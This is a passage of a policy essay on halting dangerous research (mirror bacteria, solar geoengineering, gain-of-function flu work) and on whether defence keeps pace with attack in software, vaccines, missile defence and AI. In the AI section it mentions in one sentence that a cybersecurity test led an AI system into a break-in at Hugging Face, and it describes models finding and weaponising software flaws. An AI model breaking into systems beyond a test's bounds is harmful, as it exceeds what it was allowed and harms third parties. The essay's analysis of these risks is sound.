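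The main weakness of the argument is that the danger is uncertain. It extrapolates from experiments on molecules, and nobody can confirm without making a mirror bacterium that one would spread through the environment. Participants at the British meeting also acknowledged this. Scientists expect so little benefit from this line of research that even a modest chance of disaster is reason enough to stop, though a critic could object that they are giving it up over a hypothesis.

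Official bodies have responded quickly to a technology that may be decades away. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the warning's recommendations in September 2025. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* advised that international safeguards should be in place well before anyone could create a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop and does not make a collective recommendation.

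The strongest action so far came on 20 July 2026, when Washington issued a policy that bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes this prohibition in a footnote to its rules on making pathogens more dangerous. Under the policy, scientists who fail to recognize and report prohibited work can lose access to federal life sciences money for up to five years. But stopping privately funded work would need a new law, according to the policy, and scientists may generally still design organisms on a computer. No binding global ban existed as of late September 2026, when experts met in Singapore to discuss governance.

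Eleven days after the American policy, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a plan that almost reverses Kurzweil's. They argue that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because defence might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. They treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies". They recommend that the United States promise not to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and work openly with China, because secrecy could start a race.

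That promise makes sense only if a mirror organism would endanger its maker as much as anyone else. Kalra and colleagues accept that some people may not believe this. A scientist might think the risk is exaggerated or controllable, and a government might think it could use the bacteria against an enemy without harming itself. Joy hoped that the danger to their makers would lead countries to give up biological weapons in general, but the Soviet Union developed them anyway.

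Nobody is known to have broken the halt. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism now. The scientists behind the warning said much the same in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But the original warning put the technology at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up an organism they could make.

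Deciding which steps toward a mirror cell to restrict is harder. Mirror molecules make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Chemists make such molecules piece by piece, which is slow and expensive for large proteins. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's protein-making machinery, could make these proteins much more easily, but it would also be an important part of a mirror cell. Some scientists want to prohibit it, according to WHO, but there is no consensus on where research should stop.

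The UK Government's *Mirror life* suggests drawing the line between individual components and anything that can reproduce. This rule would be easy to apply and would protect medical research, but it would still allow researchers to make every part of the organism separately. Related work is advancing. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

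### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely with particles that aircraft release into the stratosphere. Volcanic eruptions have cooled the Earth in the same way. The side effects are much less certain than the cooling and could include changes in rainfall.

In *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering* (2008), the political scientist David Victor made a version of the underground argument about geoengineering. The technology looked cheap enough for one country to use alone, and he doubted that a treaty would hold back a government that wanted it. He thought a taboo would mostly restrain the countries and scientists likely to test it responsibly, leaving its future to people who ignore such norms. He preferred open research, which would give governments experience on which to base rules. *The Geoengineering Option* (Victor,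 Morgan and colleagues, 2009) urged policymakers to take geoengineering seriously as an emergency measure.

University scientists have since been easy to stop. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, after a dispute about a patent application and the lack of rules for such tests. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment. It would have released no particles, but the flight never took place because the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The same year, officials in Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier.

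Less cautious people went ahead with geoengineering. In 2012 a company released iron into the Pacific off western Canada to stimulate plankton growth and sell carbon credits. Issues in Science and Technology's *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research* called it a rogue experiment, carried out without permission or proper thought for the environment. The release was an attempt to remove carbon dioxide, so it is better evidence of the attitudes of private ventures than of solar geoengineering itself. A critic in Our World's *Geoengineering* replied to talk of "reckless rogues" by saying that perhaps only one researcher, Russ George, who was behind the iron release, fitted the description.

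Later events have made that reply less convincing. In Mexico in 2022, the founder of the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide, without asking the government or fitting instruments to measure the result. The company began selling "cooling credits". Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, but Make Sunsets continued in the United States. A better-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, which it hopes to sell to governments.

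Victor predicted almost exactly this contrast between Harvard and Make Sunsets. Harvard, which had an advisory committee, gave up a flight that would have released nothing, while Make Sunsets released sulphur with no outside supervision. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, so the company did little physical harm. Large-scale cooling would require a fleet of high-flying aircraft, which only a government or a very large company could operate and which would be hard to hide.

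It is also unclear whether the taboo caused any of this. Investors might have backed Stardust even if Harvard had flown its balloon, perhaps with more confidence. And the taboo was never complete. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments with public oversight. The cases support Victor's claim about who stops first, but they don't show that a firmer, more formal ban would fail. In *Experiment Earth*, Stilgoe questions experts who present such technologies as inevitable.

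### Which halts held

Four conditions help explain the differences between the cases: how many people could do the work, how much anyone wanted it done, how long the halt was supposed to last, and whether the profession agreed with the halt.

| Case | Who could do it | Demand | Intended length | View of the profession | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories | Scientific, with companies just starting | Until a conference seven months later | Mostly in favour | Held |
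| Embryonic stem cells | A few laboratories at first, then many | High | No end date | Mostly opposed | Work moved, and the US caught up by 2007 |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories, with a fertility clinic | Low for disease, possibly high for enhancement | Ten years, in the 2025 proposal | Mostly in favour | One known breach, with companies preparing |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Very low | Indefinite | In favour, but divided over precursors | No known breach, but untested |
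| Solar geoengineering | Almost anyone on a tiny scale, large states on a big one | Likely to rise with temperatures | No end date | Divided | Universities stopped and start-ups began |

Five cases are too few to tell how much each condition matters, particularly since the recombinant DNA moratorium had all four in its favour. They do show that some conditions are not enough alone. Stem cell research began in only a handful of laboratories, but the policy failed to contain it because scientists wanted to do the work and donors wanted to fund it. With heritable editing, by contrast, nearly everyone in the field agreed to wait, but a single team was enough to produce three edited children.

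The cases also suggest that Kurzweil was right more often about restricted research moving elsewhere than about it becoming more dangerous. Stem cell researchers moved to other funders and countries that supervised them openly. He Jiankui and Make Sunsets are better examples of work passing to people who avoided oversight, and in both cases the profession had made it hard to get approval to do the same work properly. A halt is less likely to push work to such people if it offers a legitimate way to continue, as Asilomar did.

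A ban on mirror bacteria cannot offer that for the organism itself, and it would have to last indefinitely. It therefore depends on low demand and a small number of capable laboratories. Both could change if drug companies start using mirror ribosomes, because many more people would have a good reason to learn most of the necessary skills. The decision about mirror ribosomes may have more effect on how long the ban lasts than any declaration against the finished bacterium.

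## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

The halts that held best were short or covered things that few people wanted. In other cases, safety depends at least partly on whether defences can handle what a halt fails to stop. Kurzweil thought they could, because programmers had kept up with computer viruses, but Joy disagreed, because nobody could build a leak-proof missile shield. Each chose the example that suited his case, and both examples now have a much longer record.

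### What decides the balance

Political scientists usually measure the offence-defence balance by cost. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an army needs $3 million worth of tanks to get past $1 million worth of trenches, the ratio is 3 to 1 and favours the defender.

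Speed and coverage also matter. A cheap cure is little use if it arrives after the epidemic, and a householder has to check every window because a burglar needs only one left unlocked. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that this depends partly on whether an effective remedy exists and how easily it spreads. They thought software was an unusually favourable case, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are a much worse case. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system.

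An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that there is a separate balance between attack and defence for each pair of opponents and each goal. In its example, a country builds an impassable border wall to stop one neighbour from invading. Another neighbour has stockpiled a contagious disease but never used it, for fear that it would spread back to its own people, and the wall removes that fear. The essay acknowledges that the example works only if the wall stops nearly all travel, but Nielsen's point about vaccines is similar: a good defence can make an attack safer for the attacker.

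### Why more spending can help either side

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. A wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is worth far more than twice as much, because an invader can go round the half-length wall. They therefore expected that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment on both sides would help the attacker at first and the defender later.

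They applied this to zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers do not know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has 10 flaws. If each side finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5 on average. If each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

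This result requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers write new ones. Defenders would benefit sooner if automated tools led both sides to the same flaws. But the formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, when in practice somebody still has to fix it. If defenders fix only half of what they find, the formula becomes A × (N − D/2) / N, and the advantage never swings back:

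| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In this version of the model, better tools for finding flaws eventually favour defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find.

### Kurzweil's example after 2005

Kurzweil's main prediction about computer viruses has held up. None has destroyed the networks it infected, and computers have remained far more useful than harmful. But he overestimated how quickly defenders would act. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many organisations had still not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.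 In June another worm, NotPetya, used the same flaw and caused roughly $10 billion in damage.

Patching has not become much faster since. The credit-rating firm Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. The record supports Kurzweil on software, but partly because most attacks caused financial losses rather than deaths, so society could tolerate the delays.

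### The Mythos release

A harder test of software defence began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and gave it to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, including some in power, water and healthcare.

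Kurzweil credited open knowledge with defeating computer viruses. Anthropic's approach was closer to Drexler's idea of delaying a threat until the defences are ready, except that a private company chose the defenders.

Anthropic and its partners found flaws very quickly, with more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. The newer model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website.

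Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and their maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of flaws of every severity. By 2 November it had counted 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087 of them. Maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight of those reported.

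*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and concluded that repairs had stalled. The ledger probably lags, because Anthropic's own total rose from 421 to 629 between September and November while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

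Garrity's doubts about the quality of the findings are harder to dismiss. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

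The low repair rate makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is, because many of the unfixed flaws are minor or not real. It also excludes the repairs companies make to their own code, which are faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

The defenders' head start was short. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). One company's safeguards also don't protect against models that anyone can download and modify. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4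 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. Withholding a model therefore gives defenders about half a year before attackers can get a similar model that nobody can recall.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Building such an attack used to take an experienced professional weeks or months, according to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. Reuters also reported that, after researchers found weaknesses in the programming language PHP, some operators of government websites took their sites offline because they did not think they could patch in time.

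Patching in a hurry can also disrupt systems. The US National Security Agency lost an internal communications system while patching a flaw found with heavy AI assistance. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), this was the only one of several recent American outages that officials had publicly linked to AI.

The experts who spoke to Reuters disagreed about whether attackers would benefit overall. Stenberg thought AI tended to find exotic flaws that are hard to exploit, and Garrity noted that attackers were using almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing. So far, AI has sped up discovery much more than repair, and the adjusted formula favours the attacker when that happens. Known attacks may be scarce because the flaws are hard to exploit or because attackers have not yet caught up.

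### Why biological patches are slow

A vaccine is the closest thing in biology to a software patch. Chinese scientists released the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna finalised the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 2 December, 326 days after the genome was released, Britain became the first country to authorise the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Covid had caused about 1.5 million confirmed deaths by then.

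This was far faster than for earlier vaccines. The first injection came after 65 days, and most of the remaining 261 went on trials and manufacturing. Developers cannot easily skip the trials, because they need to know that a new product is safe and works before giving it to healthy people. To meet the G7's goal of 100 days without speeding up the first stage, they would have to do the rest in 35. The most plausible way is to do much of the work beforehand, by testing prototype vaccines against each family of viruses and keeping factories ready to switch to a new vaccine.

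Even an approved vaccine takes a long time to reach people. A phone can install a software update overnight, but someone has to give each injection, and each person has to agree to it. A year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A virus, by contrast, copies itself without further work or expense for the attacker.

The attacker has the advantage over a defence that relies on new medicines once a contagious virus is loose, but has the harder job before the release, as the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo found. The overall balance depends on how long it remains difficult to prepare an attack, since a defence too slow to stop an outbreak may still be adequate if almost nobody can start one.

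Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their idea of covering every gap suggests which defences to favour. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for every virus that someone might design, but viruses have only a few ways into the body, and the fastest-spreading viruses mostly travel through the air. The respirators and air-cleaning equipment that Esvelt proposes protect that route, so they have a better chance of complete coverage than vaccines do.

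### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield that he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze set two conditions for building it. The shield had to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. No design met both conditions. The United States spent about $30 billion before it ended the programme in 1993 without building the shield.

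Garfinkel and Dafoe's work helps to explain why more money might not have been enough. They considered missiles fired at a single warship, a simpler problem than protecting a country. If each interceptor has a probability P of hitting its missile, and the defender fires r interceptors at each of A missiles, the expected number of missiles that get past is

A × (1 − P)^r

Suppose interceptors hit 80 percent of the time. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires one interceptor at each, 2 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. To bring the number back to 2 or fewer, the defender has to fire three interceptors at each missile, since two per missile would still let 4 through. The defender therefore needs 290 more interceptors to offset 90 more missiles.

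Saturation helps the defender in the software model but not in missile defence. Interceptors would have to fill the sky densely enough to block every path, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. An attacker can also add cheap decoys, which make each interceptor less likely to hit a real warhead.

The United States is again trying to build a national missile shield, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 and which was later called the Golden Dome. In May he put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be working within about three years. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Such a system is expensive because it needs many interceptors.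 They circle the Earth constantly, so at any moment most are too far from the launch site to help.

Missile defence is more useful when a few failures are tolerable. Israel's military says its Iron Dome system stops about 90 percent of the rockets it engages. That saves many lives when each rocket can wreck a house. But Joy was right about shields against nuclear missiles, because the same success rate against a thousand warheads would let about a hundred through.

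### Whether defence has to work everywhere

Supporters of defence usually need it to succeed against several threats at once. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say that attackers have the advantage when it comes to engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. They want governments to keep advanced AI chips and the most capable models away from terrorists, which restrains particular people rather than a whole technology.

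Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), doubting that defence can succeed in every domain at once. Their worry is plausible, because even if defence in each of Buterin's four domains had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. Independence is doubtful, though, since one very capable AI system might defeat several defences at once or help to build them.

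Buterin replies that one offence-dominant domain need not be fatal. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for this. Nobody can reliably stop them in flight, but the world has survived them for eighty years because governments fear retaliation and control the supply of uranium and plutonium. Strong defences in one domain can also limit the damage from an attack in another. For example, a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid does less harm in a town that can generate its own electricity.

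Buterin's argument is weaker where a single failure could kill most people. Retaliation does not deter an attacker who wants mass death, and making a virus requires no scarce material like plutonium. Mirror bacteria would be worse still, because computer security would not help contain them. The argument therefore applies well to hacking and disinformation, but it applies to biology only if defences can at least keep a pandemic from causing a collapse.

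### Where each technology stands

The evidence supports different verdicts for different technologies. Some of them could change with measurements that nobody has yet made or published.

| Technology | Which side the evidence favours | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that its owner can update automatically | Defence, after a risky period while owners repair old flaws | Whether owners fix flaws faster than programmers and AI systems add new ones |
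| Open-source projects, hospitals and utilities that patch slowly | Attack, for now | The time from a published fix to its installation, compared with the time attackers need to exploit it |
| Known viruses with an existing vaccine | Defence, where people can get the vaccine | How quickly health services can vaccinate everyone at risk |
| New contagious viruses | Attack after release, though making the virus is still hard | How far clean air and respirators reduce transmission in ordinary buildings, and how much AI helps an unskilled person make a virus |
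| Large nuclear missile attacks | Attack | The cost of stopping one more warhead, compared with the cost of adding one, in tests with realistic decoys |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably attack, though nobody has made one | How well immune systems recognise mirror molecules, which researchers can study without making the organism |
| Self-copying nanotechnology | Unknown | Whether anyone can build a replicator at all |

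For software, the number of successful attacks would be more informative than the number of flaws found, which has dominated the argument over Mythos. The most useful record would follow a large sample of flaws from discovery until nearly every affected computer has the fix, and show which ones attackers used before then. It would also show how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they rarely find the same ones, defenders would have to fix most of the flaws in a program before attackers ran short of usable ones.

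## Whether defensive work creates the danger it is meant to meet

A defence can do harm even if it stops every attack. Joy feared that Drexler's shield might attack the biosphere, as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune diseases such as multiple sclerosis. Kurzweil replied in 2005 that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid such diseases, because without one they would die within weeks unless they lived in extreme isolation.

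### An immune system for the planet

Kurzweil's comparison is convincing for the body because germs are everywhere. But nobody has built a dangerous replicator, so a planetary shield that started work today would have nothing to fight and could only do harm. Suppose there is a chance p of an attack that would destroy the biosphere, the shield would stop a share s of such attacks, and there is a chance m that the shield would destroy the biosphere itself. The shield makes the world safer only if

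s × p > m

If the chance of an attack is 1 percent and the shield would stop 90 percent of attacks, developing the shield lowers the overall risk only if the work itself adds less than 0.9 percentage points of risk.

Immune systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, during which countless animals died of infections or of their own defences. Autoimmune diseases still affect about 5 to 10 percent of people. A species can survive that error rate because most of its members stay healthy, but a system defending the whole biosphere would lack that safeguard because there is only one biosphere.

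Drexler hoped to find the faults beforehand by testing shields in artificial habitats in space. If a shield runs in n habitats without failing, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They would need more than 330 habitats without a failure to bring that limit below 0.9 percent, and they would still learn nothing about conditions they had not thought to include.

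Kurzweil thought computer security had already produced an immune system of this kind. On 19 July 2024, in something like an autoimmune attack, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The damage was temporary because technicians could repair the machines, often by hand. Similar damage to an ecosystem might be permanent, because nobody knows how to restart one.

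In an imaginary conversation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, Charles Darwin points out to him that defensive nanobots spread thinly through living things would look just like the first stage of an attack, and that a hacker could make them copy themselves without end. Kurzweil answers that people will have to be careful. That risk makes Freitas's version of the shield more attractive, because if defenders cannot copy themselves, the damage they can do is limited by how many their factories can make. But Kurzweil expected such a shield to become too slow eventually.

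### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

Governments have paid for defensive research that first creates a threat. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, altered bird flu viruses until they spread through the air between ferrets. Bird flu rarely spreads between people, but by then it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to find out whether bird flu could ever cause a pandemic, and which genetic changes health officials should look for in wild viruses.

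American officials added the genetic changes to their watch list. Critics replied that a change that matters in one strain may have no effect in another, and that few countries collect samples quickly enough to act on such a warning. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. The board reversed its position the following March, and the journals published both papers in 2012.

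This kind of work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Estimates of its danger differ by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance of an accidental pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 percent for each year one laboratory did such work on flu. Fouchier replied that, with his own laboratory's precautions, an accidental pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

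The test for a shield also applies here, with s as the share of a natural pandemic's harm that the research would prevent. Suppose the chance of a natural bird flu pandemic is 1 percent a year and an accidental one would be equally bad. The research would then have to prevent between 1 and 10 percent of the harm to be worth the risk of an accident by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, while almost any benefit would be enough by Fouchier's. Neither side has measured s, and the calculation leaves out deliberate misuse of the results.

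### The American rules since 2014

In the summer of 2014 a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such projects. The reviewers later approved new bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. The public learned of the approvals only when the journal *Science* reported them in 2019.

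On 5 May 2025, the day before stricter rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for new rules within 120 days. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya rejected the defensive case for the research, saying that it "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident (Reason, 2025). According to the University of Maine, NIH gave grant holders less than two weeks, until 30 June, to identify any affected projects. But the deadline for the new rules passed, and in September Reason reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

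The U.S. Government policy, finally released on 20 July 2026, replaced a list of pathogens with a definition based on outcomes. Federal money may not support research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, infect new hosts, resist drugs or escape detection.

Defenders may want to know these things too. A vaccine developer, for example, might test whether a virus could evolve to escape the vaccine. The policy permits work on vaccines and other countermeasures, and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh their benefits against the possible harm. The policy does not explain how an experiment could pass this review if it also met the definition of prohibited research.

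If a project might produce one of the outcomes, an independent board must review it before it gets federal money. The board should normally finish within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it. Scientists must declare whether their own projects are covered, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

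Microbiologists objected that the definition is too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and better training instead. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported similar concerns among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

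It is too early to judge the effects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept the projects the agency had already flagged on hold until it issued its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes through mid-November, still described them as paused. The most useful evidence would be a public record of cases in which an enhanced virus led officials to take steps that ordinary monitoring would not have prompted. Without that record, the arguments for both the ban and the research rest mostly on judgement.

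### The anthrax letters

Defensive work can also create danger by giving people access to weapons material. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the government later paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

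In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins had spent years working on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his charge, partly through rare mutations. They believed he was afraid his vaccine programme was failing and wanted to revive interest in it. Ivins had killed himself the week before the FBI named him, so no court tested the case.

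In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it, and the Justice Department had overstated those results. The committee did not review the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, so its report weakens the case against him but does not clear him.

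The committee accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain, which American laboratories used to test vaccines. The spores therefore probably descended from a laboratory stock, whoever mailed them. That probable origin supports Joy's concern about defensive work better than the case against any one person does.

The government responded by raising biodefence spending from well under $1 billion a year to several billion, and before the end of the decade more than 10,000 people had permission to handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. Much of this work was useful, but it also increased the number of insiders who could misuse what they handled. If each of 10,000 people had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them did. Finding the culprit would still be difficult. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense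 has warned that the country is not fully ready to determine who was behind the next attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

### Hunting for viruses

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find unknown viruses in wildlife before they reached people. Its organisers hoped to collect over 800,000 samples in Africa, Asia and Latin America and find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. They would then identify those most likely to threaten people, so that health services could prepare.

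Critics feared that collectors might infect themselves in places people rarely visit. Esvelt was more worried about the ranking, because attackers could use a published list of viruses that could cause pandemics to choose which ones to make. A virus in a remote cave may have little chance of ever infecting a person, but once its genome and ranking are public, that chance depends on how many people can build it and whether any of them wants to.

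USAID ended DEEP VZN, its virus-hunting programme, in 2023, less than two years after announcing it. Senators and some White House advisers had also raised concerns about it. Ending the programme removed a possible source of early warning, but its value was doubtful. PREDICT, an earlier USAID programme, had spent about ten years and $200 million looking for viruses without warning the world about the one that caused Covid.

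No attacker is known to have used the results of a virus hunt, so the case for ending the programme rests on predicted rather than observed misuse. The choice to end it was easier because safer methods offered much of the benefit. Health services can look for new infections in people who work with animals, and sewage monitoring can find a virus that has already begun to spread, without ranking thousands of other viruses.

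### AI built for defence

With AI, the defensive tool and the weapon can be the same program. Claude Mythos Preview helped Mozilla repair Firefox using the same skills an attacker would need to break into it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy, and that suppressing such abilities broadly could hold back defensive research.

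This problem can arise even if a company doesn't work on weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI's general scientific ability had increased concern about biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Failing to rule this out is a weak finding, and language models often gave novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security Newswire summarised. But AI has advanced a great deal since that trial.

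Testing AI for dangerous abilities is defensive work that can go wrong, as it did when a cybersecurity test led to the break-in at Hugging Face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for AI tools that favour defenders, but also for harder tests of AI's ability to attack computers. It recommends retraining openly released models to do harm, to see what a criminal could do with them.

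Fouchier and Kawaoka's bird flu viruses would probably not have existed without the research, whereas most of these AI tests uncover an ability the model already has. AI companies build capable models anyway, and without the tests a company would release a model without knowing about the ability. This is a good reason to keep testing, but in better isolation. Retraining a model to do harm is closer to the bird flu work, because it creates something dangerous that somebody could steal.

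### When a defence looks like preparation for attack

A defence can also be dangerous because of how rivals interpret it. The steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

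A missile shield can give a rival a reason to build more missiles, or even to strike before the shield is ready, because the shield is much more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and one has a shield that stops 90 percent of those fired at it. If its rival attacks with everything, about 100 warheads get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads, the rival can retaliate with only 100, and about 10 get through.

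The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. President Reagan later offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev doubted the offer because the United States would not share even milking machines. The United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and cited the withdrawal as the reason. No country has launched a nuclear strike to stop a rival's shield, so the record gives more support to the fear that defences cause an arms race than to the fear that they provoke a first strike.

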